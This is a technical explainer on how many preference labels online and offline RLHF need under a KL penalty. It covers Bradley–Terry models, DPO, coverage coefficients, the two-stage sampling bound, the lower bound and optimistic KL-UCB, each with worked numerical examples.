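# How many preference labels online alignment needs, and how that compares with offline RLHF

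## The learning problem and its vocabulary

Preference-based alignment trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. It follows pre-training on a large body of text and, usually, supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped produce ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) explain in *RLHF Workflow* that comparisons are used because people struggle to rate an answer accurately on an absolute scale and find it easier to choose between two.

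Comparisons take time and money to collect, and methods differ in when they collect them. An offline method learns from a fixed set gathered before training began. An online method keeps generating answers from the model in training and collects judgements on them. Theoretical results, most of them from 2023 onwards, give the number of comparisons each approach needs before the trained model comes within a chosen distance of the best one possible. Traditionally, this number grows with the inverse square of that distance. Under some assumptions it grows only with the inverse, which means far fewer comparisons when the distance is small.

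### One comparison

Each prompt x comes from a fixed pool. A labeller, who may be a person or another model, reads two answers to it, a1 and a2, and returns only one bit, which is 1 if the labeller prefers a1 and 0 if the labeller prefers a2. A policy π is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The reference policy π0 is the model before alignment.

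Theorists treat the whole answer as a single choice, although a model writes it one token at a time. This makes the task a contextual bandit, in which the learner sees a context, makes a choice and receives feedback, and the choice doesn't affect the next context. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, consider this simplification reasonable because the model's own sampling is the only source of randomness between one token and the next.

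To get from bits to something a learner can maximize, most papers assume the Bradley–Terry model. Each answer has a hidden reward r(x, a), and

P(a1 beats a2 | x) = σ(r(x, a1) − r(x, a2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose that for some prompt answer A has reward 1 and answer B has reward 0. The labeller then picks A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73. With rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability falls to about 0.52, close to a coin toss. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a prompt leaves the preferences unchanged. The labels are also noisy by construction. Many of the theorems confine rewards to the range from 0 to 1, where even an answer with the highest reward loses to one with the lowest about 27% of the time.

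The model excludes cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a general preference model, which allows cycles because it doesn't assume that preferences come from a reward.

### Reward against drift

A policy that simply maximized reward would always give the single highest-scoring answer. This is rarely what developers want, partly because the learner has only an estimate of the reward, and partly because any one reward leaves things out. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, mention a reward for safety, whose maximizer tends to refuse every request. The usual remedy is the KL-regularized objective:

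J(π) = E[r(x, a)] − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π0).

The first term is the expected reward when π answers the prompts. The second is a penalty for moving away from π0. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(a|x)/π0(a|x)) over answers from π, and it is zero when the two policies are the same. Raising η gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, so the policy can move further from π0. Estimating the penalty requires fresh samples from the model in training, because the average is over π's own answers, but it requires no labels.

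A formula gives the policy that maximizes J:

π*(a|x) = π0(a|x) · exp(η · r(x, a)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the Gibbs policy. It keeps every answer that π0 might have given and tilts the odds towards the better ones.

In the earlier example, answers A and B have rewards 1 and 0. If π0 gives A only 20% of the time and η = 1, the formula multiplies 0.2 by e ≈ 2.72 and leaves 0.8 unchanged. Rescaling the resulting 0.54 and 0.80 to sum to 1 gives A a probability of about 40%, so the best policy under this objective still gives the worse answer more often than the better one. With η = 0.1 the probability of A rises only to 22%, and with η = 5 it rises to 97%.

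The values of J at η = 1 show why. The Gibbs policy has a reward of 0.405 and a penalty of 0.109, so J is 0.295. Staying at π0 gives a reward of 0.2 and no penalty, so J is 0.2. Always answering A gives the full reward of 1 but has a penalty of log 5 ≈ 1.61, so J is −0.61, much worse than not training.

Many papers write the penalty weight as β or γ instead of 1/η. Xiong and colleagues write it as η, so a large η in their formulas keeps the model close to π0.

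### Two routes to the same policy

Reward-model RLHF has two stages. The first fits a reward function r̂ to the comparisons by maximum likelihood, which means picking the candidate reward function under which the observed bits are most probable. The second runs a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), to maximize J with r̂ in place of the true reward.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the stages. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began by turning the Gibbs formula around:

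r(x, a) = (1/η) · log(π*(a|x)/π0(a|x)) + (1/η) · log Z(x).

Z(x) is hard to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is a formula for the labeller's preferences in terms of the policy alone. Writing a⁺ for the preferred answer and a⁻ for the other, DPO chooses the policy that minimizes

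−Σ log σ( (1/η) · [ log(π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)) − log(π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)) ] ),

where the sum runs over the labelled pairs. The running example confirms the algebra. At η = 1 the Gibbs policy multiplies A's probability by 2.02 and B's by 0.74. The logarithms of those two factors differ by exactly 1, the true gap in reward, so the policy implies the labeller's 73% without any separate reward model.

Suppose that comparisons are unlimited and both methods solve their optimization problems perfectly. Reward-model RLHF then recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. The constant does not affect the Gibbs policy, so the second stage produces π*. DPO also produces π*, because it matches the true preference probabilities and only π*, whose ratio to π0 is proportional to exp(η · r), does so.

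According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), this equivalence requires a reward model that can represent the true reward and a policy model that can represent π*. Reward-model RLHF does at least as well as DPO if only the reward model meets its requirement, and the reverse holds if only the policy model does. Even when both methods lead to the same policy, they can need different numbers of comparisons. The paper constructs a task whose reward depends on only a few of many features, where a separate reward model learns from far fewer comparisons than DPO does.

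### Three things called "online"

The literature uses "online" for three procedures, and they have very different label bills.

In the strictest sense, an online learner gets new labels on new answers in every round. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) compares this with the offline case, where all the answers come from π0 and nothing the learner infers can change the data it sees. Online, the answers in round t come from a policy that reflects the first t − 1 labels, and the new label helps determine the policy for round t + 1. The KL penalty always refers to the original π0, not the previous round's policy. Each round uses one new label, so running T rounds requires T labels.

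Song and colleagues instead use "online" for methods like PPO, in which the model generates new answers throughout training and a reward model, fitted once to a fixed set of comparisons, scores them. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, describes the loop: the policy generates completions, the reward model scores them, and a frozen copy of the starting model supplies the KL penalty. The loop may run for thousands or millions of batches without any new labels. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) calls the same pipeline "offline", a more useful name when counting labels, because its labels never change.

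Batched collection lies between these. In the scheme of Dong and colleagues, each iteration draws m prompts, samples two answers to each from the current policies, collects m labels, adds them to the existing data and retrains. T iterations use T × m labels. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, concede that such methods are only "partially online". Batching is still the practical form, since nobody can have a human rater label answers at every training step.

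The labeller may also be a model rather than a person. Dong and colleagues could not afford human raters, so they trained a preference model on open datasets and had it judge each new batch. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO in the same way, with a preference model that learns from the offline pairs and then annotates new answers. In the theorems, every query to the labeller counts as a label, whether a person or a model answers it. In experiments like these, the only human labels are those in the original data, so later rounds add no new evidence about what people prefer. These experiments can show that fresh answers help, but not how many human judgements they save.

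### Counting labels

The suboptimality of a learned policy π̂ is J(π*) − J(π̂), which is how far its value falls short of the best achievable value. In the running example at η = 1, π0 has suboptimality 0.095 and the policy that always answers A has suboptimality 0.90. The sample complexity of a method is the number of labelled comparisons it needs to reduce suboptimality to a target ε.

For the KL-regularized objective, suboptimality is itself a distance. Substituting the Gibbs formula into J gives

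J(π*) − J(π) = (1/η) · KL(π ‖ π*).

Papers do not all measure ε on the same scale. Kim and colleagues, for instance, report how close the learned policy is to π*. Near the optimum, KL divergence grows as the square of the distance between the parameters of two policies. The same data can therefore give a rate of 1/ε² when ε is a distance in parameters and 1/ε when it is a shortfall in J.

The traditional 1/ε² rate comes from the statistics of coin flips. Each preference label is like a flip of a coin whose bias depends on the gap in reward between the two responses. After n flips, the observed share of heads typically differs from the true probability by about 0.5/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many flips. The typical error is about 5 percentage points after 100 flips, 2.5 after 400, and 0.5 after 10,000.

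No decision rule can avoid this. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), a textbook, proves that with fewer than 1/(16ε²) flips, the probability that a rule reaches a given verdict differs by less than one half between a fair coin and one with a bias of ε. For ε = 0.01, this means that fewer than 625 flips can't give a reliable answer. With K coins, the number of flips needed grows to the order of K/ε².

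Preference labels make learning slightly harder, because when two answers differ in reward by ε, the labeller picks the better one with probability only about 1/2 + ε/4. A learner that must choose between the two answers loses ε if it chooses the worse one, so it needs on the order of 1/ε² labels to keep its loss below ε.

The coin argument shows that identifying the better answer takes many labels, but the KL-regularized objective does not require identifying it. When two answers nearly tie, π* splits its probability between them almost as π0 does, and a small error in the estimated rewards changes the learned policy only slightly. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to obtain a 1/ε bound.

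Online methods often come with a guarantee of a different kind. Regret adds up the suboptimality of every policy the learner used along the way:

Regret(T) = Σ [J(π*) − J(π_t)], summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) includes a short lemma that converts regret into sample complexity. Suppose regret over T rounds is at most c · log T for some constant c. The average suboptimality is then at most c · log T / T. A mixture policy can match this bound by picking one of the T policies uniformly at random and answering with it. Its expected reward is the average of their expected rewards, and its KL penalty is at most their average penalty because KL divergence is convex, so the mixture is within c · log T / T of the optimum. This gap is at most ε when T is about (c/ε) · log(c/ε).

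With c = 1, a target of 0.01 takes about 650 rounds and a target of 0.001 takes about 9,100. According to *Adaptive Weighted Averaging* (2026), regret in online optimization more typically grows as √T. The same averaging then gives an error of 1/√T, so the two targets take 10,000 and 1,000,000 rounds. The guarantee applies to the mixture, but a developer would normally deploy the last policy.

A rate of 1/ε times logarithmic factors is called near-linear, meaning nearly linear in 1/ε. It is easy to confuse with linear convergence, a term from numerical analysis for an error that shrinks by a constant factor in every round. An error that halves each round falls below ε after about log₂(1/ε) rounds, a far smaller number:

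| Target ε | 1/ε² | 1/ε | Rounds, if each round halves an error that starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Kim and colleagues use both "linear" and "exponential" for this same behaviour, which is confusing. The last column also counts rounds, not labels. If every round needs the same batch of m labels, the total is m · log₂(1/ε), though m may be large. If the batch has to quadruple each time the error halves, the total again grows as 1/ε².

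### What the bounds depend on

Besides the target ε, a sample complexity includes factors for how hard the reward is to learn and how informative the data are. These factors can easily matter more than the power of ε.

Nearly all the theorems assume realizability: the true reward function is in the class the learner considers. For a finite class of N functions, the number of labels needed grows with log N, so squaring N only doubles it. For infinite classes, N becomes the number of functions needed to approximate every member to within a small tolerance. DPO similarly needs its policy class to contain π*. Shi and colleagues doubt that either assumption holds in practice. They point to InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, which paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy.

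Coverage describes how well the data-generating policy samples the answers that the target policy would give. If π0 almost never writes the kind of answer that π* favours, labels on π0's answers may provide little information about that kind of answer. The crudest measure of coverage is single-policy concentrability, written C*, which is the largest value of π*(a|x)/π_D(a|x) over all prompts and answers, where π_D is the data-generating policy. When the data come from π0, the running example has C* ≈ 2.0 at η = 1 and 4.9 at η = 5. Global coverage, the strictest condition that Song and colleagues discuss, bounds the ratio for every policy, not only π*. This bound is 5 in the example because some policy always answers A. Song and colleagues also define a local version, which bounds the ratio only for policies within a given KL divergence of π0.

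The penalty limits how large these ratios can get. Wu and colleagues show that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, no Gibbs policy can raise the probability of an answer by more than a factor of e^η, which is about 2.7 at η = 1 and 22,000 at η = 10. The ratios can be much larger in real training. Dong and colleagues cite a 2022 Anthropic paper in which the average ratio between the trained policy and π0 passed e^25, or about 72 billion.

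Probability ratios can also exaggerate the difficulty, since a reward model may generalize from common answers to rare ones. The coverage coefficient D² in Zhao and colleagues' 2024 paper allows for this by comparing reward functions instead of probabilities. D² is the largest possible ratio between two candidate reward functions' squared disagreement on any single answer and their average squared disagreement on answers from π0. If candidates that agree on π0's typical answers must agree everywhere, D² stays small, however rare some answers are. For a reward that is a weighted sum of d features, a well-chosen π0 brings D² down to the order of d.

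The eluder dimension plays a similar part for learners that choose their data in sequence. Its definition uses a ratio for each round, which is the most that two candidate reward functions can differ on the new answer, relative to how much they differed on all the earlier data. The eluder dimension is the largest sum of these squared ratios, each capped at one, that any sequence of answers could produce. Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe it as the number of times that new data can "surprise" the model. If every answer has its own unrelated reward, every new answer is a surprise, and the dimension is roughly the number of possible answers, which is enormous for text. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features, the dimension is about d, up to logarithmic factors, because the surprises run out once the data span the feature space. The eluder dimension depends only on the reward class, not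 on the reference policy, and it takes the worst case over everything the learner might sample.

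## Two-stage sampling: the first 1/ε bound

The first analyses of preference learning under a KL penalty gave label counts of order 1/ε², about the same as without the penalty. Xiong and colleagues studied a learner that starts with a fixed set of comparisons and then collects new ones in batches, for a reward that is a weighted sum of d features. For each new prompt, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from a second, fixed policy. The learner refits the reward after every batch of m labels. After about d · log d batches, at least one of its policies has a suboptimality of order d/√m, plus a term that depends on how well the initial set covers the optimal policy. Each batch therefore needs about d²/ε² labels and the whole run about d³/ε², ignoring logarithms and a factor for the range of the reward. The initial set has to be about as large as the new data. Xiong and colleagues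 consider this realistic because Meta's Llama 2 used 1.5 million open-source comparisons and 1.4 million new ones.

A faster rate was already known for a related problem without labels. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agent exploring an unknown environment without rewards, and trying to make its path as unpredictable as possible, needs a number of episodes that grows as 1/ε. For an agent that maximizes reward plus λ times the randomness of its actions, the number grows as 1/(λε). This bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty towards the uniform policy, so λ corresponds to 1/η. The proof bounds the value lost by half the square of the estimation error, summed over the steps of an episode. Estimates accurate to √ε are therefore good enough, and they take about 1/ε samples. The gain disappears if the goal is reward alone. The bonus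 shifts a policy's value by about λ per step, so λ has to shrink along with ε, and 1/(λε) becomes 1/ε² again.

*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) applied the idea to preferences, using expert demonstrations. The learner first imitates the expert, then collects comparisons between the imitator's attempts, fits a reward to them, and maximizes it with a KL penalty towards the imitator. About 1/ε labels bring it within ε of the best plain reward, if it also has about 1/ε demonstrations from an expert who is already within ε/15 of the optimum. If the expert never acts randomly, imitation alone gets within order ε with that many demonstrations, and the labels add nothing. The labels help when the expert is random and slightly suboptimal, because imitation then guarantees only an error of order √ε.

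Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe their 1/ε bound as the first for this objective. Given the 2023 result, the claim is fair as long as it refers to learning from comparisons with an ordinary π0 and no near-optimal expert to copy.

### The procedure

Their method, two-stage mixed-policy sampling, has five steps:

1. Draw m prompts, sample two answers to each from π0, and collect m labels.
2. Fit a reward function r̂0 to those labels by maximum likelihood.
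3. Form its Gibbs policy, π̂0.
4. Draw n new prompts, sample two answers to each from π̂0, and collect n more labels.
5. Fit a new reward function r̂ to all m + n labels, and output its Gibbs policy π̂.

The first three steps are ordinary reward-model RLHF. The method then adds one more round of labelling, using answers from the resulting policy. The learner gives no bonus to uncertain answers, and both answers in each pair come from the same policy.

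### Why small reward errors cost so little

Write Δ(a) = r̂(a) − r(a) for the error in the estimated reward of an answer to some prompt. Xiong and colleagues start from an exact identity for the Gibbs policy π̂ of any estimate r̂:

J(π*) − J(π̂) = E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r] − (1/η) · KL(π* ‖ π̂).

As Zhao and colleagues reconstruct it, the older derivation of a sample complexity drops the last term, which can only reduce the loss, and bounds the other two by the typical size of the error. After n labels on π0's answers, the typical error on such answers is of order 1/√n. The error on the answers of π* and π̂ can be larger by a factor of at most C_GL, the global coverage bound. The loss is therefore at most of order C_GL/√n, so about C_GL²/ε² labels are enough to bring it down to ε.

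This route misses a cancellation. The first two terms add up to

Σ (π̂(a) − π*(a)) · Δ(a), summed over answers,

which multiplies the error in the reward by the change that this error causes in the policy. Under the KL penalty, a small error changes the probabilities only slightly, in proportion to ηΔ, so the whole expression is of order ηΔ². Without the penalty, the policy always gives the answer with the highest estimated reward. A tiny error can then move all the probability from one answer to another.

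Suppose π0 gives two answers equally often, their true rewards are 0.1 and 0, and the estimate swaps them. A policy that maximizes plain reward picks the worse answer and loses 0.1. With η = 2, the Gibbs policy gives the better answer 45% of the time instead of 55%, and loses about 0.01 in J. If the true rewards are 0.01 and 0 and the estimate again swaps them, the plain-reward policy loses 0.01 and the Gibbs policy only about 0.0001.

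Zhao and colleagues turn this into a precise statement by following a path from the true reward to the estimate. Let f = r + γΔ, with γ between 0 and 1, and let π_f be the Gibbs policy of f. A calculation with derivatives shows that for some f on this path,

J(π*) − J(π̂) = ηγ · Var_π_f(Δ) ≤ η · E_π_f[Δ²],

averaged over prompts. The variance appears because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer leaves the Gibbs policy unchanged. (The lemma as printed omits the factor γ, which its proof includes. Since γ is at most 1, the inequality holds either way, and the theorem needs only the inequality.)

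Suppose two answers are equally likely under π0, their true rewards are 1 and 0, and η = 2. The optimal policy gives the better answer 88.1% of the time. If the learner overestimates the better answer's reward by 0.1 and estimates the other reward correctly, its policy gives the better answer 90.0% of the time. The table compares the actual loss with the two bounds.

| Overestimate of the gap | Actual loss in J | Squared-error bound | Older bound |
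|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00025 | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.0009 | 0.018 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.0034 | 0.07 | 0.4 |

The squared-error bound is about twenty times too large here, because it drops γ and replaces the variance with the mean square. But halving the error cuts both the loss and this bound to about a quarter, while it only halves the older bound.

The mean squared error of maximum likelihood falls as 1/n. If the labels were on answers like those π_f gives, the loss would be of order η/n, and about η/ε labels would be enough. But nobody can sample from π_f, because it depends on the true reward.

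### Why coverage adds instead of multiplying

The first batch of labels solves this problem. It only has to bring the error in the estimated reward below 1/η for every answer, and that threshold doesn't depend on ε.

That threshold comes from the Gibbs formula. An error of 1/η in the reward changes exp(η · r̂) by a factor of at most e ≈ 2.7. If r̂0 and r̂ are both within 1/η of the true reward r everywhere, then f, which lies between r̂ and r, is within 2/η of r̂0. After allowing for the normalizing constants, π_f gives any answer at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as π̂0 does. The learner can therefore collect the second batch by sampling from π̂0, which covers π_f up to a constant that doesn't depend on ε.

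The coverage coefficient D² from the previous section determines how many labels the first batch needs. For comparisons, its definition first subtracts a constant for each prompt, since labels can't reveal it. After m labels, the mean squared error under π0 is of order e^B · log N/m. Here B is the range of the reward, N is the effective size of the reward class, known as its covering number, and the factor e^B arises because lopsided comparisons carry little information. The squared error on any one answer is at most D² times this average. Setting that equal to 1/η² gives the size of the first batch, and setting the loss from the second batch equal to ε gives the size of the second:

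m of order η² · D² · e^B · log N, and n of order (η/ε) · e^B · log N.

With these two batches, the theorem guarantees that π̂ is suboptimal by at most order ε, with high probability. When the reward is a weighted sum of d features, log N is about d times a logarithm. Zhao and colleagues prove the same result for numerical ratings instead of comparisons, with B² replacing e^B.

Only n depends on ε, and only m depends on D². If all the labels came from π0, the same inequalities would give a total of order ηD²/ε, so coverage would multiply the 1/ε term. With η = 1, D² = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, and without the common factor e^B · log N, a single batch from π0 needs about 100,000 labels, while the two-stage formula gives 1,000 + 100 = 1,100. Including the constant e⁴ in the second batch raises the two-stage total to about 6,500.

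Because of the constant, the two-stage bound is no better than the single-batch bound when D² is below about 55, although the two-stage method may still be better in practice. The bound also shows no advantage for two stages when ε is larger than 1/η, because the first batch alone is then larger than the single-batch total.

The final fit has to include the first batch because those labels keep r̂ within 1/η of the truth on answers that π̂0 rarely gives. The second batch alone couldn't guarantee this.

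A third batch would gain little in this analysis, since π̂0 already covers π_f to within a constant. Earlier methods needed many more rounds. Xiong and colleagues use about d · log d batches, and Zhao and colleagues say a hybrid method needs on the order of A online iterations when there are A possible answers. Using fewer rounds matters when people do the labelling. According to Xiong and colleagues, Anthropic and Meta collected new comparisons from updated models about once a week, which would suit two large batches far better than an update after each label. However, to follow the theorem exactly, a developer would have to know D² in advance to choose m, and the paper contains no method for measuring D² for a language model.

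### The lower bound

Zhao and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the η/ε term in general. Their hard case has M equally likely prompts with two answers each. For each prompt, one answer has reward c and the other 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. This gives 2^M candidate reward functions, so log N is of order M.

With T labels, each prompt receives about T/M of them. By the coin-flip argument, it takes on the order of 1/c² labels to tell which of a prompt's two answers is better. A learner that can't tell does best to give both equally often, which costs about ηc²/8 when ηc is small. To make this cost comparable to ε, the proof sets c² to a multiple of ε/η. Each prompt then needs about η/ε labels, and all M prompts together need about Mη/ε. If η is so large that ηc is no longer small, the cost of not knowing grows in proportion to c, which leads to M/ε² instead.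 The full lower bound is of order

min(η/ε, 1/ε²) · log N,

for any η above 4 and any ε below 1/256. The second term takes over once η exceeds 1/ε.

The lower bound applies to every learner, online or offline. In the hard case there is only one pair of answers to compare for each prompt, so choosing what to sample can't help. Online data therefore can't bring the label count below η/ε on every problem. It can reduce the number of extra labels needed because of poor coverage, and in the two-stage theorem it does this by removing D² from the 1/ε term. The lower bound has no counterpart to η²D² or e^B, so it leaves open whether a better method could avoid them.

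### Coverage measured by probabilities

Zhao and colleagues prove a second version of their theorem under Song and colleagues' local coverage condition, which limits probability ratios instead of differences between reward functions. Let C be the limit for policies within a KL divergence of 2ηB from π0. Then it is enough for m and n both to be of order

C · (η/ε) · e^B · log N.

This improves on the C²/ε² that Zhao and colleagues derive from Song and colleagues' analysis, as long as η is well below C/ε. But coverage now multiplies 1/ε. A limit on probability ratios doesn't rule out a large reward error on a single rare answer, so the first batch can't guarantee errors below 1/η everywhere. The proof instead goes directly from π0 to π_f, which adds a factor of C, and doesn't use the second batch. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether an additive bound is possible under this condition.

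Taken literally, C can be enormous. For example, a policy could copy π0 99% of the time and otherwise give one particular answer that has probability 10⁻³⁰ under π0. Its KL divergence from π0 would be only about 0.6, below the limit of 2 that applies when η and B are both 1, but it would raise the probability of that answer by a factor of 10²⁸.

The proof requires the ratio only for Gibbs policies, though, and Wu and colleagues' bound from the previous section limits that ratio to e^η when rewards lie between 0 and 1. On this reading, the nominally weaker theorem can be more useful when η is small. At η = 1, the coverage factor is at most about 2.7, however large D² is, and all the labels can come from π0. At η = 10, the factor can reach about 22,000, so the two-stage bound would be much better for a reward class with a moderate D².

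### Simulations and assumptions

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data, repeating each run ten times. Each prompt was a random direction in ten dimensions, and each of the five possible answers had a hidden vector of length 5. The reward was the inner product of the prompt and the answer's vector, and π0 chose among the answers at random. For the same total number of labels, splitting them equally between π0 and the intermediate policy gave a much smaller suboptimality than taking them all from π0. The number of labels needed also depended strongly on η.

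These simulations confirm that a second batch can help, but they satisfy nearly every assumption of the theorem. The true reward is in the class the learner fits, and the Gibbs policy is trivial to compute with five answers. π0 also covers the answers well, since it gives each one 20% of the time.

For a language model, coverage is the hardest of these assumptions to justify. D² has to hold for every prompt and every answer that π0 could give. If the reward of each answer were unrelated to the rest, D² would be at least one over the probability of the rarest answer. For a response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, that is about 10³⁰. The theorem is therefore useful only if rewards generalize from common answers to rare ones. Even with a reward built from d features, D² is of order d only if π0's answers vary along every feature, and developers train π0 for the quality of its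 answers rather than their variety.

Poor coverage also makes underestimates harder to correct than overestimates. If the first fit overestimates a rare answer, π̂0 gives that answer more often, so the second batch tends to correct the mistake. But when the fit underestimates a rare good answer, π̂0 gives it less often than it should, and the second batch may contain no examples of it because the method has no bonus to encourage exploration.

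The bound B on rewards matters because it enters the result through the factor e^B, which is 2.7 when B = 1, 148 when B = 5 and about 22,000 when B = 10. A range of 5 isn't extreme, since it means that labellers prefer the best answer to the worst about 99.3% of the time. Zhao and colleagues note that the factor is common in RLHF theory. They also point out that a developer can clip a separate reward model to keep it within a range, but that this doesn't work for DPO, whose implied reward has no built-in limit. The theorem therefore covers two-stage reward modelling but not a two-stage version of DPO, which would need its own proof.

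The theorem also assumes that the learner's reward class contains the true reward and that the learner finds the exact maximum-likelihood estimate in that class. Neither is guaranteed with neural networks, but the squared-error inequality holds for any reward estimate. A persistent error of 0.1 on the answers that matter therefore adds at most about 0.01η to the loss. More labels won't remove this loss, so the 1/ε rate applies only down to the level set by the reward model's limitations.

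Exact policy optimization is a stronger requirement, because the inequality holds only for the Gibbs policy of r̂. Zhao and colleagues assume an oracle that returns this policy and suggest approximating it by methods such as rejection sampling, which draws answers from π0 and keeps the higher-scoring ones more often. Rejection sampling needs no labels, but it may take up to e^(ηB) draws on average for each answer it keeps, or about 22,000 when ηB = 10. Training a network with PPO avoids those draws but only approximates the Gibbs policy. If training falls short of the maximum of the estimated objective, the loss in J can grow by an amount of the same order as the shortfall, so a target of ε = 0.001 requires optimization to about that precision as well as enough labels.

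## Optimistic sampling: when 1/ε turns into 1/ε²

The two-stage bound is useful only when π0 covers the possible answers well, and the method can miss a rare good answer whose reward the first fit underestimates. Bandit theory has an old remedy for underestimates called optimism. The learner adds to each estimated reward a bonus proportional to the estimate's uncertainty, so it tries unfamiliar answers more often. Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined optimism with the KL penalty in an algorithm called KL-UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), which reaches a 1/ε rate without any coverage condition on π0.

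### The algorithm

KL-UCB repeats four steps:

1. Draw a prompt, sample one answer from the current policy, and collect a noisy numerical rating of it.
2. Fit a reward function r̂ to all the ratings so far by least squares.
3. Work out a bonus b for each possible answer.
4. Make the next policy proportional to π0 · exp(η · (r̂ + b)).

The bonus is proportional to the ratio that defines the eluder dimension, computed over the reward functions that fit the past ratings about as well as r̂ does. An answer therefore gets a large bonus if those functions still give it different rewards. The bonus is capped at 1, the full range of the reward.

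When the K possible answers have unrelated rewards, a simpler bonus is enough. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses √(2 log(TK/δ)/N(a)), where N(a) is the number of ratings of answer a so far and δ is the allowed chance of failure, and caps the estimate plus bonus at 1. With 100 answers, 50,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the bonus is above 1 for the first 36 ratings of an answer. It falls to 0.61 after 100 ratings and 0.06 after 10,000.

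The KL penalty limits the effect of a bonus. A bonus of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e^η, so at η = 1 an answer that π0 gives one time in a million stays very rare. This does little harm, because π* rarely gives that answer either.

### Why overestimates are safer

In the two-stage analysis, the loss is at most η times a mean squared error, but the mean is over answers from π_f, a policy that nobody can sample. Optimism replaces π_f with the learner's own policy. If r̂ + b is at least as large as the true reward r for every answer, then

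J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ η · E_π_t[(r̂ + b − r)²].

The proof follows the path from r to r̂ + b, along which each answer's reward rises in proportion to its overestimate. This shifts the policy towards the answers with the largest errors, so the mean squared error keeps growing and is largest at the end of the path, where the policy is π_t. If some errors were negative, the policy would shift away from those answers, and its samples could miss the largest errors.

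Suppose π0 gives answer A 1% of the time and answer B otherwise, and η = 5. If A has reward 1 and B has reward 0, π* gives A 60% of the time. A learner that wrongly estimates A's reward as 0 stays at π0 and loses 0.17 in J. The right-hand side of the inequality is only 5 × 0.01 × 1² = 0.05, so the inequality fails. If instead A's true reward is 0 and the learner estimates it as 1, the learner gives A 60% of the time and loses 0.42, well below the bound of 3.0. This immediate loss is larger, but most of the next ratings will be of A, and they will correct the estimate.

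The rest of the argument adds up the rounds. With high probability r̂ + b exceeds r by at most 2b, so regret is at most 4η times the sum of the mean squared bonuses. Earlier analyses added up the bonuses without squaring them and got regret of order √T. The squares add up to about the eluder dimension d, times a logarithmic factor, which gives regret of order

η · d · log(N · T)

for a class of N reward functions. By the usual conversion, about ηd · log N/ε ratings are enough.

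This bound doesn't depend on D² or any other measure of π0's coverage. However, it multiplies 1/ε by d, whereas the two-stage bound only adds D² to 1/ε. With η = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 100, and ignoring constants and the common factor log N, KL-UCB needs about 10,000 ratings whatever π0 is. The two-stage method needs about 200 if D² is 100, but about 10³⁰ if D² is 10³⁰. Going by these bounds, optimism is worthwhile when coverage is poor or unknown.

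KL-UCB also has practical drawbacks. It updates the policy after every rating, and computing its bonus requires searching over pairs of candidate reward functions, which is a good reason to drop the bonus, as Wu and colleagues do. The guarantee also assumes realizability, meaning that the true reward is in the class of candidate functions. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to classes that contain only an approximation of the true reward. Its regret bound has extra terms for the approximation error, and its main guarantees require knowing the size of that error in advance in order to enlarge the bonus.

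### Decisions with several steps

Treating a whole answer as one choice makes less sense when a user or a software tool responds between the model's turns. Zhao and colleagues therefore extend KL-UCB to problems with H steps, where each choice affects the situation at the next step. The learner works backwards from the last step. At each step, it estimates the value of each choice, which is its immediate reward plus the best regularized value achievable afterwards, and adds a bonus.

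The proof replaces π* with the learned policy one step at a time, so the single-step inequality applies to each replacement, with the error in the estimated value in place of the error in the reward. That error can accumulate over all the remaining steps. Squaring the accumulated error and summing over the H replacements introduces a factor of H², so regret is of order ηH²d, up to logarithmic factors, where d is now the sum of the eluder dimensions of all H steps.

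The regret is therefore still logarithmic, but this requires Bellman completeness, a stronger assumption than realizability. For any candidate value function at one step, the learner's class must also contain the values that function implies for the previous step.

### Two regimes for K separate answers

For K answers with unrelated rewards, the general bound is too pessimistic. Both the eluder dimension and log N are about K, up to logarithms, so it gives regret of order ηK² log²T. Ji and colleagues improve K² to K and show what happens when the penalty becomes weak:

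- If η ≤ √(T/K), regret is at most of order ηK log²T.
- If η ≥ √(T/K), regret is at most of order √(KT), up to logarithms.

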